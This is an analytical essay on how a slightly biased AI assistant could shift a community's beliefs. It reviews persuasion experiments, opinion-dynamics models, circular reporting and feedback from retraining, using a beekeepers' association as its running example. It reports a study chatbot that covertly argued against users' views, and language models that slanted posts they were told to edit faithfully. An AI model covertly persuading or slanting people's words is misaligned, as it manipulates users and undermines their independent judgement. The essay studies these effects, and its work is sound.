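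Earlier experiments did find that people grow more biased with repeated exposure. In one task in Glickman and Sharot (2024), *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI system biased in one direction. When the system disagreed with them, they changed their answer 32.72% of the time. Over repeated rounds, their own judgements became more biased. The same pattern appeared with other tasks and systems, including a widely used image generator.

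People can also retain a bias after the biased advice stops. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), volunteers classified images of tissue samples in a mock medical task, with recommendations from a fictitious AI system that made a consistent error. Those who had worked with the recommendations kept making the same error after the recommendations stopped. However, *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (2025) found that generative AI can reverse a stereotype as well as strengthen it.

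These tasks are a poor model of how a beekeeper seeks advice over a year. The participants made quick judgements one after another and saw the system's answer each time, so they encountered the bias far more often in one sitting than a member would in a season of occasional questions about mites. They also had little to go on besides the images and the advice. The experiments make it likely that people can learn a bias through repetition, but they don't show that occasional exposure is enough.

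### An eight-week field experiment

The best evidence so far that the danger to individual readers is small comes from *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which directly tested thinly spread exposure. In a preregistered eight-week experiment, Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

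Eight weeks of hidden argument moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, these shifts were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because chatbots can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation.

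If the three groups were equal in size, the margin of error for a comparison between two of them would be about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers would narrow it. The hidden argument's effect of 0.034 is therefore hard to tell from zero, but it is clearly far below the open conversation's 0.36. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had little time to fade. But if only a third of that effect lasted a month, as Rand reported for American participants, the remaining 0.12 would still be more than three times the hidden argument's effect.

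How much we can learn from this about accumulation depends on how often the topic came up. If it came up once for the typical user, halfway through, and 40% of any shift remains after a month, the single exposure would have moved people by about 0.08 standard deviations at the time. Opinions on a five-point scale often have a standard deviation of around one point, so this would be close to the 0.1 points that Shu and colleagues found. The two results would then be consistent, and the effect would have stayed small because people seldom discuss economic policy with a chatbot. If the topic instead came up every week, each exposure would have moved people by only about 0.01 standard deviations, and hidden argument would hardly work even with repetition.

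The final figure of 0.034 fits both cases. In a Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of US adults said they used chatbots for election information, which makes the first case more plausible, at least for politics. The distinction doesn't matter much for Kalla's conclusion about democracy, since people who rarely raise a topic are rarely exposed, whatever each exposure does. It matters a great deal for the beekeepers, who ask about mites whenever they have them.

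Unlike new beekeepers, Kalla's participants already had a view to defend. The chatbot argued against that view, and the plausibility check that Sperber and colleagues describe should work best in that situation. Shu and colleagues chose events on which most people had no view. No long field experiment has yet combined the two designs by giving people slanted answers for months on a factual question about which they had no opinion. That would be the most informative test, and its result is hard to predict from the existing ones. People without an opinion are easier to move, but the next source may move them back just as easily.

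The effect of longer exposure depends on how much of each shift lasts. If shifts fade steadily at the rate assumed above, weekly exposure reaches about four-fifths of its maximum effect in eight weeks, and continuing for a year would add little. If part of each shift is permanent, the effect could keep growing in proportion to time. At 0.034 standard deviations every eight weeks, it would reach about 0.22 in a year, more than half the effect of the open conversation. Eight-week results can't distinguish these two cases, but a follow-up some months later, with no further exposure, could.

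The experiment measured only the users, not the people they talked to. In an association of 1,000 members, a shift of one percentage point means ten people, too few to change the handbook unless they influence others.

### The missing effect outside the laboratory

Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, looked for evidence of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections and found very little. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, about 90% of it by Republicans. Successful late persuasion should have made Republicans beat their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. One campaign that sent voters text messages from a chatbot got replies from 1.7% of them. Tadepalli adds that the first five foreign influence operations that OpenAI documented among its users all scored 2 or lower on a six-point scale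 of how far such operations spread.

His explanation is that experiments make persuasion unusually easy, because participants have agreed to pay attention and they treat the AI system as a trusted source by default. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, similarly argues that being persuasive is the easy part, and that the hard parts are getting someone's attention and then shifting a view they already hold.

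In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) built this idea into their estimates by splitting persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. The probabilities of the two steps multiply, so a chatbot that persuades 20% of the people it talks to will persuade only about 0.3% of a population if 1.7% respond. Simon reports their estimate that persuading one voter, including the cost of reaching people, costs $48 to $75 with a language model, which is cheaper than the $100 for traditional campaign methods, but not drastically so.

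For a trusted source, the first step is already complete, because nobody has to interrupt a beekeeper who has just typed a question about mites. Tadepalli, who limits his argument to AI systems that communicate information and opinions directly in politics and on social media, regards default trust as an artificial advantage of the laboratory, but members ordinarily trust the assistant in this way. This only partly answers his argument, because Kalla's participants had also chosen to talk to their chatbot, and most of them kept their views.

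The election results are also a weak test of slow influence. Voters can discount AI-produced campaign advertisements because they know they are advertisements. Polls can miss for many reasons unrelated to persuasion. A slant that had built up over several years would already have shaped the answers people gave pollsters, so it would produce no late swing. Tadepalli's comparison of polls with results therefore couldn't have found such a slant, if one exists.

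Attitudes may be the wrong thing to measure. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI system raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points. It also found no correlation between the effects on attitudes and the effects on behaviour. The lack of correlation weakens the sceptics' case, because a small change in attitudes does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. It equally weakens the alarming laboratory results, since most of them also measured attitudes. The conversations in this study were persuasive, so the rise in signatures is not evidence of what a quiet slant would do.

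Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026), in *What Would Jeeves Do?*, found changes in behaviour without any attempt to persuade. In July 2026 they surveyed about 4,000 Americans and had some of them talk with an AI assistant for up to five minutes about inflation and what it meant for their spending and saving. Most people asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally advised them to cut back. The advice changed how people's expectations about inflation carried over into their planned and actual spending. Their uncertainty about inflation, their explanations for it and their understanding of economic concepts stayed largely the same. The study doesn't show distortion, because the researchers arranged the conversations and cutting back may have been good advice. But a survey of what these people believed about inflation would have missed most of the assistant's effect. A beekeeper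 could likewise switch to a more expensive treatment on the assistant's advice without forming much of an opinion about which treatment works better.

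## How a small distortion spreads from person to person

If eight weeks of hidden argument had as little effect on the beekeepers as on the users in Kalla's experiment, about ten of the 1,000 members would change their minds. Whether those ten matter depends on what happens when they talk to the other 990.

The simplest mathematical model of how beliefs spread through conversation is the DeGroot model. Each person repeatedly replaces their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of the people they listen to. They don't consider where those beliefs came from or whether two of them came from the same source.

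### When averaging makes a crowd wise

Suppose again that each beekeeper has an estimate of the newer treatment's advantage, in percentage points, and that the true advantage is zero. Member i gives member j's estimate the weight Tᵢⱼ. Each member's weights add up to 1 and can include some weight on their own current estimate. In every round, all members update by the rule

pᵢ(t) = Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · pⱼ(t − 1)

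If influence can travel from any member to any other, and beliefs don't merely swap back and forth, the members' estimates converge on a single value. This value is the average of their starting estimates, weighted by each member's influence. Members gain influence when influential members listen to them.

Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, worked out when this process leads to the truth. They assumed that the starting estimates are independent and correct on average. As the group grows, its consensus then converges to the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks to zero. Otherwise, that member's error still affects the consensus, however many other errors cancel out.

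When all links run both ways and everyone weights their contacts equally, a member's influence is their number of contacts divided by the total for all members. If 1,000 beekeepers have ten contacts each, each has an influence of 1/1,000. Ten converts who each overestimate the newer treatment by 2 points will raise the final consensus by only 0.02 points. Conversation dilutes a one-off error like this, so if the argument stopped after eight weeks, Kalla's result would be no more alarming for a community than for an individual.

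A source that everyone consults breaks the condition. Suppose each member adds the assistant as an eleventh contact and, generously, that the assistant gives all members equal weight in return. It then has 1,000 of the 12,000 total contacts, which gives it an influence of 1/12. In an association of a million members, its influence would still be 1/12. Golub and Jackson call a group prominent if everyone outside it gives it at least some minimum weight, directly or through others. They show that a crowd is wise only if no small group stays prominent as the crowd grows, but the assistant stays prominent on its own. They also found that how fast people reach agreement is unrelated to whether they agree on the truth, so a rapid consensus among the beekeepers would not be evidence that they were right.

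### A source that never changes its view

Suppose an assistant always favours the newer treatment by the same amount. In every round, each member updates their estimate by giving the assistant's estimate a weight of b and dividing the remaining 1 − b among all the members' estimates, including their own. If all members start with the same estimate, the gap between their estimate and the assistant's is multiplied by 1 − b each round, so a fraction (1 − b)ᵗ of it remains after t rounds. An assistant that averaged its answers with its users' opinions would at least be open to correction.

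At b = 0.02, half the gap is gone after about 34 rounds, and only 13% is left after 100. If members discuss treatments once a month, they move halfway to the assistant's view in just under three years. A smaller weight only delays full agreement with the assistant. At b = 0.002, closing half the gap takes about 346 rounds. The number of members and how much they talk to one another make no difference, since they are all moving in the same direction.

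This result is so extreme because the members never learn anything from their hives. They only pass opinions to one another, and everything new comes from the assistant.

### How independent evidence limits the error

Now let the members also give a weight of g in each round to independent evidence, such as their own colony records or trials they read about without the assistant's help. Call the members' shared estimate x, the assistant's view s and the truth θ. The update becomes

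x(t + 1) = (1 − b − g) · x(t) + b · s + g · θ

The estimate stops changing when x = (b · s + g · θ)/(b + g). The members' final error is then b/(b + g) times the assistant's error. With b = 0.02 and g = 0.06, they end up with a quarter of it, so an assistant that exaggerates the newer treatment's advantage by 2 points leaves them wrong by half a point. Other amounts of evidence give these results for b = 0.02:

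| Weight on independent evidence (g) | Final error, as a share of the source's error | Rounds to cover half the distance to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 34 |
| 0.01 | 67% | 23 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 17 |
| 0.06 | 25% | 8 |
| 0.18 | 10% | 3 |

This matters more than the 34 rounds, because it gives the size of the lasting error, and almost every real community has some evidence of its own. A weak influence can also do more harm than a strong one. A club that gives its assistant a weight of 0.10 and independent evidence 0.30 ends up with a quarter of the assistant's error, while a club that gives each of them 0.01 ends up with half. Experiments on individual readers measure something like b, but to predict how wrong a community will become, we also need to know how often its members encounter evidence that didn't come from the source.

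The beekeepers' error can also grow without any change in the assistant. If members stop keeping records because asking is easier, and g falls from 0.06 to 0.02, their final error doubles from a quarter of the assistant's error to half of it. Unevenly spread evidence has roughly the same effect. If only one member in ten keeps usable records and gives them a weight of 0.06, the average weight is 0.006, and the association ends up with about 77% of the assistant's error.

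The weight on independent evidence, g, will also differ between questions. Anyone can check a dose, so g is large and a slanted answer won't last. For a small difference between two treatments, a sensible member will give very little weight to the results from ten hives. The formula assumes that the evidence is correct on average and that members pool it well enough for the random errors to cancel out. Either assumption could be wrong. For example, if beekeepers who lose colonies talk about it more than those who don't, the evidence will be slanted too.

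### Forceful and stubborn agents

*Spread of Misinformation in Social Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and ParandehGheibi, 2009) models a society in which people meet in pairs. When two regular members meet, both adopt the average of their beliefs, so a member at 0 and a member at 2 both leave at 1. Other members are "forceful", meaning they can influence someone without changing their own belief. If the member at 2 is forceful and the regular member gives their own old belief a weight of only one tenth, the regular member leaves at 1.8 and the forceful one stays at 2. Forceful members do sometimes update their beliefs, as many influential sources do, and this assumption is enough to make everyone's beliefs converge.

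The truth in this model is the average of all the starting beliefs, and Acemoglu and colleagues measure misinformation by how far the final consensus is expected to fall from it. Misinformation is lower in a well-connected society, where there are many paths between any two people, because forceful agents are moderated by hearing from the rest of society before they can spread their own views very far. In a society of separate clusters with few links between them, forceful agents mostly hear from people they have already influenced. For one class of well-connected networks, Acemoglu and colleagues prove that misinformation disappears as the society grows, provided the number of forceful agents is limited and none of them reaches the whole society.

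An assistant that all the members use fails the last requirement, so the beekeepers can't rely on this protection. Another result in the paper fits their situation better. If a forceful agent gets all its information from a small group and influences everybody else, every member of that group has the same excess influence, even those with little or no direct contact with the agent. An assistant whose only material on mites came from one enthusiastic forum would in effect spread that forum's average opinion.

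Acemoglu and colleagues leave out agents who know the truth and try to mislead others. They also leave out cases with several forceful agents who never change their opinions, because beliefs would then never settle. If two assistants permanently favoured different treatments, the beekeepers could keep switching treatments indefinitely, depending on which assistant each had consulted last.

Vial and Subramanian (2019), in *Local non-Bayesian social learning with stubborn agents*, modelled a network that includes stubborn agents, or bots, who always report the same extreme falsehood. In every round, each regular member observes a noisy signal of the true state and combines it with their neighbours' beliefs. In large networks, the regular members first come close to the truth but later "forget" it and end up believing the falsehood, instead of settling somewhere between the two as the reasoning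 above would predict. The change comes when the number of rounds exceeds roughly one divided by the share of bots among the agents a typical member listens to.

The cause is how members in this model add up evidence. After t rounds, a new observation is one of t, so its weight (g above) falls as 1/t, while the weight on the bots (b) stays the same. If the members give the bots a combined weight of 0.02 and everyone is equally exposed to them, the members' error is about 9% of the bots' error after 10 rounds, 36% after 50 and 90% after 500.

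This result depends on members discounting new observations but not new answers from the bots. A beekeeper with twenty years of records has good reason to give little weight to one more season, and equally good reason to give little weight to one more answer from the assistant. Members in the model don't discount the answers, because the bots' apparent confidence grows as fast as if they too had gathered new evidence every round. The result would apply to a real community if people treated each repetition of a claim as new evidence. If experienced members discounted observations and answers equally, the final error would stay close to b/(b + g).

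### When an AI system edits what people say to each other

In all of these models, members pass on their beliefs in their own words. Many people now ask an AI system to polish a post before they publish it, and the system can change what others read even if the writer's view stays the same. LinkedIn offered a feature for improving posts for more than two years before discontinuing it. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models introduce a slant when they polish posts.

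Tsirtsis and colleagues took human-written arguments and social media posts on 13 contested topics, including abortion, gun control and nuclear energy, and had nine language models from five families draft new posts or improve existing ones. They instructed the models to preserve the voice and meaning of the original. They then used automatic classifiers to score each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and compared the scores before and after editing. In the main analysis they counted only edits that left a post on its original side, since few people would publish a post that contradicted their own view.

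All nine models slanted the posts they edited. When the 12-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 improved posts, it moved them toward "in favour" on every topic in that part of the test except atheism, where it moved them toward "against". The other models behaved similarly, though a few combinations of model and topic showed no statistically significant shift. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with the slant (0.41). When asked about atheism, they expressed a positive opinion, but they tended to make posts about it more negative. Asking a model what it thinks about a topic is therefore a poor test of how it will edit posts about it.

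Classifiers produced the scores, so part of each shift might be a change of style that was scored as a change of stance. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told the models to take various ideological viewpoints, and the measured slants moved in the expected directions. No human writers took part, so the experiment doesn't show how often people would accept such edits. It also measures how far a post moves from its writer's opinion, which isn't necessarily a move away from the truth.

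To study the effect on a whole network, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin-Johnsen model from mathematical sociology, in which people never entirely give up their initial opinion. Each person updates by the rule

xᵢ(t + 1) = λᵢ · xᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) · Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ · f(xⱼ(t))

Here λᵢ is the weight person i keeps on their initial opinion, Wᵢⱼ is the weight they give to person j, and f is the change the AI system makes to every opinion as it passes from one person to another. The same rule covers systems that explain other people's posts to readers, such as Grok on X. The paper also reports a slant in Grok.

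Suppose everyone starts with an opinion of 0.5, and each person's later opinions give a weight of 0.2 to that starting opinion and 0.8 to the posts they read. An AI system edits every post, changing the opinion it expresses from x to 0.95x + 0.05. The first edit raises 0.5 to 0.525, a shift of 0.025. After reading the edited posts, people move to 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.525 = 0.52. In the next round, the system raises 0.52 to 0.544, and people move to about 0.535. Opinions eventually settle where x = 0.1 + 0.8 × (0.95x + 0.05), which gives x ≈ 0.583. The total shift of 0.083 is about 3.3 times the shift from the first edit.

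The network amplifies the slant only because the system edits in every round. Each edit adds a little to a shift that people have already absorbed from earlier posts, while the weight on their initial opinions pulls them back. For a linear edit of the form mx + c, in a population whose members are equally stubborn and whose influence on one another is balanced, Tsirtsis and colleagues show that the final shift is

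(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

times the average shift from a single round of edits. With m = 0.95, the multiple would be close to 20 if people kept almost no weight on their initial opinions. If they kept about half, the final shift would be slightly smaller than that of one edit.

The assistant and independent evidence are balanced in the same way. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI system as an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion, which in the example is 1, the only opinion the system leaves unchanged. In each round, the system has a weight of 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, against 0.2 for people's initial opinions. People therefore move 0.04/0.24, or one sixth, of the way from 0.5 to 1. But initial opinions only hold people to where they started, even if they started out wrong.

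Tsirtsis and colleagues then simulated the process on parts of real social networks. The largest set of results came from a Twitter network of about 80,000 users and 1.7 million follower links, with edits based on Gemma 3's edits to real posts. The system edited every post by a fixed share of users and left the other users' posts unchanged. On abortion, the average user began on the "against" side and stayed there without the edits, but moved toward "in favour" as the share of users with edited posts rose. The shift was largest, at up to 8.9 times the average one-off shift, where opinion was almost evenly divided and the system favoured the minority. Simulations on Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

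The figure of 8.9 is the highest in a range of settings, and it compares the result of 100 rounds with a single edit. It also assumes that users who adopt the tool write every post with it. But the model leaves out any effect on the writers, whose attitudes moved toward the assistant's position in experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues. Even a mild slant could matter for the beekeepers if most of them used the same assistant to tidy up their forum posts about mites, because members who never ask it about treatments would still read its wording.

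### Errors in retelling

People also change messages without any help from software. *Learning through the Grapevine* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2020) recounts how a tweet about a "street style shooting" for an advertisement at Oxford Circus in London turned within minutes into a warning to stay safe from a shooting. The paper also cites a study of online memes in which one meme was reposted more than 470,000 times, and about 11% of the copies introduced a change.

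Suppose each person who passes on a message about the mite treatments has a 5% chance of reversing it, so that "the newer one is better" becomes "the newer one is no better", or the other way round. After one step, the message is right 95% of the time and wrong 5% of the time, a difference of 0.9. Each further step multiplies this difference by 0.9. After 20 steps, the difference is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the message is right about 56% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

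Hearing from more people can make up for this, but *The Fragility of Social Learning with Noisy Messages* (Jackson, Malladi and McAdams, 2026) shows that the number needed grows exponentially with the length of the chains that messages pass through. At a 5% error rate, every ten additional steps multiply the number of independent chains a listener needs by about eight, even if no message gets lost on the way.

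This holds only if listeners know exactly how errors occur. The 2026 paper's main result is that listeners who are even slightly unsure whether errors are more common in one direction than the other cannot learn from long chains, however many independent sources there are. Jackson and colleagues prove this for ideal listeners, who know how far each message has travelled and reason perfectly by Bayes' rule.

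Suppose a beekeeper hears an unlimited number of messages about a newer treatment, each after 20 retellings, and 56% of them say it is better. She would hear this if the treatment really were better and people reversed the message 5% of the time in both directions. She would also hear it if the treatment were no better and people changed "no better" to "better" 6.4% of the time and "better" to "no better" 3.6% of the time. More messages won't help her tell which is true unless she can rule out this small difference in error rates. After 40 retellings, rates of about 5.15% and 4.85% would be enough to mislead her. After three, no pair of error rates that add up to 10% could cause the same confusion, because about 86% of messages would favour the treatment if it were better and people reversed messages equally often in both directions, while at most 27% would favour it if it were no better.

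Distance therefore matters more than volume, and the chains between beekeepers are fairly short. With ten contacts each, most of the 1,000 members could reach one another in three or four steps. Long chains are more of a problem on large platforms, where Jackson and colleagues report in the 2020 paper that some chain letters travelled a median distance of more than a hundred links. Most changes to a meme don't reverse its meaning, though, so an 11% rate of change implies a much lower rate of reversal.

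Errors in retelling weaken falsehoods as much as truths, but they don't protect a community from a slanted assistant, because every member can get its answers directly. The results of a careful keeper in another county reach most members second- or third-hand, if at all, so these errors reduce the weight members give to independent evidence but not the weight they give to the assistant. If that evidence arrived after 20 retellings and members discounted it in proportion, its weight would fall from 0.06 to about 0.007, and their final error would rise from 25% of the assistant's to about 73%.

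A system that edits messages could also cause the kind of uneven error that Jackson and colleagues find so harmful. If members know that people sometimes garble messages but don't know that the system's edits are biased in one direction, they will mistake this bias for evidence about the treatments.

### How well the models describe people

Laboratory experiments on social learning mostly use a guessing game. The computer picks one of two answers, and each participant receives a private clue that is usually right. Participants then guess repeatedly while seeing what their neighbours in a network guessed. Researchers compare the participants' guesses with the DeGroot model and with ideal reasoning by Bayes' rule.

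Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, ran such games in networks of seven, with 665 people from Indian villages and 350 students in Mexico City. They estimated that 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students reasoned like Bayesians, and that the rest followed the majority of their neighbours. The margins of error are wide, but the villagers clearly looked more inclined to follow the majority. Some groups got stuck because their members had more links with one another than with outsiders. When such a group agreed on a wrong answer that fully Bayesian participants would have changed, villagers kept it 94.6% of the time and students 30.3%.

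Participants in this game could pass on only a choice between two answers, whereas the DeGroot model lets them pass on beliefs of any strength. When people share exact estimates, even a weight of 0.02 moves everyone a little in each round. When they see only which treatment their neighbours use and follow the majority, one slanted voice among ten changes nothing unless the others are almost evenly divided. An association whose members mostly agree could therefore ignore the assistant for years, while a divided one could quickly adopt its error. The error would then persist because members would keep following the majority.

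People also count the same information twice in other experiments. *Network Structure and Naive Sequential Learning* (2017) found that learning from others improved accuracy twice as much in sparse networks as in dense ones, which fits the paper's theory that people overlook how much their neighbours' views overlap. More conversation among the beekeepers might therefore make them more confident without making them more accurate. *Experiments on Belief Formation in Networks* (Grimm and Mengel, 2018) found that participants in seven-person networks did discount overlapping information, though more crudely than a Bayesian would. The DeGroot model matched more individual decisions than the Bayesian one, but each model predicted only about 25% to 30% of the beliefs groups finally agreed on.

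The evidence on networks with a central figure is mixed. *Learning in Networks*, an experiment on large networks, found that a network with a few highly connected "celebrities" was more likely to sustain a wrong consensus than the other two it tested, as the DeGroot model predicts. But *Behavioral and Structural Barriers to Information Aggregation in Networks* (Agranov, Gillen and Persitz, 2026) found that people in groups of 18 copied well-informed neighbours too rarely. They held on to their first guess when most of their neighbours disagreed, and they often ignored a central participant who could see everyone's guesses. Neither the DeGroot model nor the Bayesian one fitted the results, even when Agranov and colleagues added random mistakes or extra weight on a person's own view.

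Such reluctance would protect the beekeepers from a slanted assistant, as a large λ does in the model of Tsirtsis and colleagues. But people may be less reluctant to follow a source with a good reputation. In another treatment, Agranov and colleagues gave the central participant no private clue, and so no first guess to stick to, and told everyone so. With this reason to trust the central participant, the others copied that person more often, and the group's accuracy improved. An assistant with 196 correct answers out of 200 also gives people a reason to trust it.

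The models also keep trust fixed, but people trust a source less when it contradicts what they know. Members would therefore give a heavily distorted source less weight over time, so the simple formulas exaggerate the effect of a large distortion. The assumption is more realistic for a 2-point slant, because survival varies far more than that from winter to winter and members would seldom notice a contradiction. Trust can also rise. If the assistant's good advice on other matters led members to raise its weight from 0.02 to 0.06, while the weight of independent evidence stayed at 0.06, their final error would double from a quarter of the assistant's error to half of it.

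## How the error returns as apparent confirmation

As the beekeepers come to prefer the newer treatment, their preference shows up in forum posts, product reviews and the association's handbook. A careful newcomer who checks the assistant's advice will look in those places and find that they agree with it.

Journalists and intelligence analysts call it circular reporting when a claim seems to come from several sources but all of them got it from one. In 2008 a student invented the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a Latin American relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. Two years later the *Independent*, the *Daily Express*, *Metro* and the *Daily Telegraph* all printed the name on the same day, and books published by the universities of Chicago and Cambridge repeated it too. Wikipedia editors could now cite the press to support it. In May 2014, after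 the *New Yorker* had exposed the error, a Wikipedia editor asked others not to restore the name without a source from before 2008. Somebody replied that this was using one newspaper article to refute another, and that people on the internet did now call coatis Brazilian aardvarks.

The reply is partly reasonable for a name, since a name becomes real when enough people use it, but recommending a mite treatment doesn't make it work any better. The editor's rule about dates was a sensible test of independence, because a source older than the error can't have copied it.

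### Five reports or one

Suppose a newcomer is 50% sure that the newer treatment is better. She then hears that it is better from the assistant, the handbook and three neighbours. Each report is right three times in four, so one report triples the odds. If all five are independent, they multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, and she should be 99.6% sure. If the handbook and the neighbours copied the assistant, she has heard one report five times, so the odds are 3 to 1 and she should be only 75% sure. If she mistakes the copies for independent reports, she will put the risk of error at one in 244 when it is one in four.

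Usually she won't know which is the case. The next table shows how sure she should be after five unanimous reports, depending on how likely she thought they were to be independent before she saw them. The reports are assumed to be either all independent or all copies.

| Prior probability that the reports are independent | Justified confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| 0% | 75.0% |
| 50% | 79.7% |
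| 90% | 91.8% |
| 99% | 98.6% |
| 100% | 99.6% |

Even a newcomer who considers copying and independence equally likely should end up close to 75% confident that the report is true, because copies always agree, whereas five independent reports of this quality would all be right only 24% of the time. Unanimity is therefore a sign of copying as well as of truth, and she can rely on it fully only if she already has good reason to think the reports are independent.

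### An assistant that learns from its users

The newcomer isn't the only one who reads the forum. Developers retrain AI systems on new text and let them search the web, where some of the text repeats what earlier versions told people. In the models of the previous section, the assistant either never changed its view or took part in the conversation like any other member. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model the retraining itself. (Two of them, Acemoglu and Ozdaglar, also worked on the 2009 model of forceful agents.) They add to DeGroot averaging an AI system that learns from the members' beliefs and feeds the result back to them:

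a(t + 1) = ρ · a(t) + (1 − ρ) · Σᵢ αᵢ · pᵢ(t)

pᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − βᵢ) · Σⱼ Tᵢⱼ · pⱼ(t) + βᵢ · a(t)

Here a is the system's output, pᵢ is member i's belief, and Tᵢⱼ is again the weight that member i gives member j. The training weight αᵢ is member i's share of the material the system learns from. These weights add up to 1 and can be unequal simply because some people post more than others. βᵢ is member i's reliance on the system. The updating parameter ρ sets how much of its previous output the system keeps, so a low ρ means fast updating. Members first talk only to one another, while the system forms its first output from their starting beliefs.

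Members start with one unbiased estimate each, all equally informative, and receive no further evidence. The group's best possible estimate is therefore the average of these starting estimates. Acemoglu and colleagues define the *learning gap* as the distance between that average and the consensus the members eventually reach. The system improves learning if it makes the gap smaller than conversation alone would.

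Now divide the beekeepers into two equal groups, one of which posts on the forum nine times as much as the other. When members talk, they give both groups' views equal weight. Without the AI system, each group would have 50% of the influence on the consensus and the learning gap would be zero. Let everyone's reliance on the system be 0.2, the updating parameter 0.5 and the training weights 0.9 and 0.1. For a symmetrical case like this one, the general solution reduces to

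influence of group i = (αᵢ + k/2) / (1 + k), where k = (1 − ρ)/β

With k = 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, the frequent posters' influence is (0.9 + 1.25)/3.5, or 61%. The other group has 39%.

Suppose the frequent posters start out 2 points too favourable to the newer treatment and the others 2 points too unfavourable. After one round of conversation, everyone reaches the correct value, zero. But the system has learned from a forum where the frequent posters wrote most of the posts, so its first output is 1.6 points too favourable. This moves the members to 0.32 in the next round, then to 0.42 and 0.44, while the system's output falls towards theirs. The members, who were right before they consulted the system, all settle with it at 0.46. Anyone who then checks a member's belief against the system's output will find that the two match, which will seem to confirm the belief even though both are wrong.

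### How fast and how widely the system learns

Faster updating would help in this example. The frequent posters' influence falls to 57% when ρ is 0.1 and rises to 77% when ρ is 0.9, because a slow system keeps its lopsided first summary for longer.

The main result of Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, favors slower updating. They consider a majority and a minority whose members talk mostly within their own group. Developers rarely know how separate such groups are, or how much each relies on AI, so Acemoglu and colleagues ask whether any choice of training weights would shrink the learning gap across a range of possibilities. They prove that a range of weights works if the system updates more slowly than a certain threshold, but that above this threshold the weights that work form a set of measure zero, which means that practically none do.

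An association with a two-to-one majority shows why. Suppose its members are ten times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other. The majority holds two-thirds of the evidence, but conversation alone gives it 78% of the influence, because its members keep hearing their own views repeated. If the minority relies heavily (0.5) on a fast system (ρ = 0.1) and the majority hardly uses it (0.05), the system improves learning only if the majority supplies less than about 50% of the training material. If the reliance is reversed, the majority must supply more than about 62%. A developer who doesn't know which group uses the system more therefore can't choose a share that improves learning in both cases. With a slow system (ρ = 0.95), learning improves in both cases if the majority supplies 60% of the material. The majority then has 67% of the influence in the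 first case and 59% in the second.

The slow system does better because it keeps more of what people knew before they began to influence one another. A fast system mostly passes on what they believe now, after each group has reinforced its own views. But early material is worth keeping only if the developer collected it in reasonable proportions, and the forum in the earlier example did not provide it in such proportions.

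A bad enough mixture does harm at any speed. If both groups rely on the system equally and a two-to-one majority supplies more than 80% of the material, the system always widens the learning gap, and the effect grows as the groups become more separate. Favouring the minority is also risky. When people rely on the system only a little, giving the minority extra weight helps if the groups are moderately separate, but it overcorrects if they mix freely and does harm if they hardly talk.

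Acemoglu and colleagues also compare one global AI system with several local ones. Suppose most beekeepers live in the lowlands and know about pesticides, while the hill beekeepers know how to get colonies through winter. Each local system covers one topic and learns only from the group that knows it. That group also relies on the system more than the other group does. Under these assumptions, the local systems improve learning on both topics compared with no AI. Replacing them with a single global system, which uses the same training weights for every topic, worsens learning on at least one.

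With one set of weights, the lowland group has the same influence on every topic. If it has 70% of the influence on pesticides, where it should have all of it, it also has 70% on wintering, where it should have none. The informed groups' shares of influence on their own topics therefore add up to 100%, and any gain on one topic is a loss on the other. With local systems, these shares can add up to more than 100%. If each group in the example gives the system for its own topic a weight of 0.3 and the other system 0.1, with ρ at 0.5, the informed groups have 91% of the influence on pesticides and 63% on wintering, compared with 78% and 22% from conversation alone.

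Much of this advantage comes from assuming that a local system learns from knowledgeable people. A specialised mite assistant that learned from one enthusiastic forum would also be local, and it could be worse than a global one. The model also leaves out later evidence. Members who kept colony records and gave them some weight would gradually correct the consensus, just as they limited the error of an assistant with fixed views.

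Retraining a model on machine-made text can also make the model itself deteriorate. Acemoglu and colleagues cite earlier work by Shumailov and colleagues on this problem, called *model collapse*. Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that developers can avoid much of the deterioration by keeping the original human data and adding the new text to it. This protects the model's quality, but a beekeeper still can't tell which forum posts came from the assistant.

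### When confidence grows faster than evidence

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a steady supply of fresh evidence won't prevent a lasting error if people and an AI system keep mistaking each other's beliefs for independent evidence. They hypothesize that this feedback loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that contrary evidence can hardly shift.

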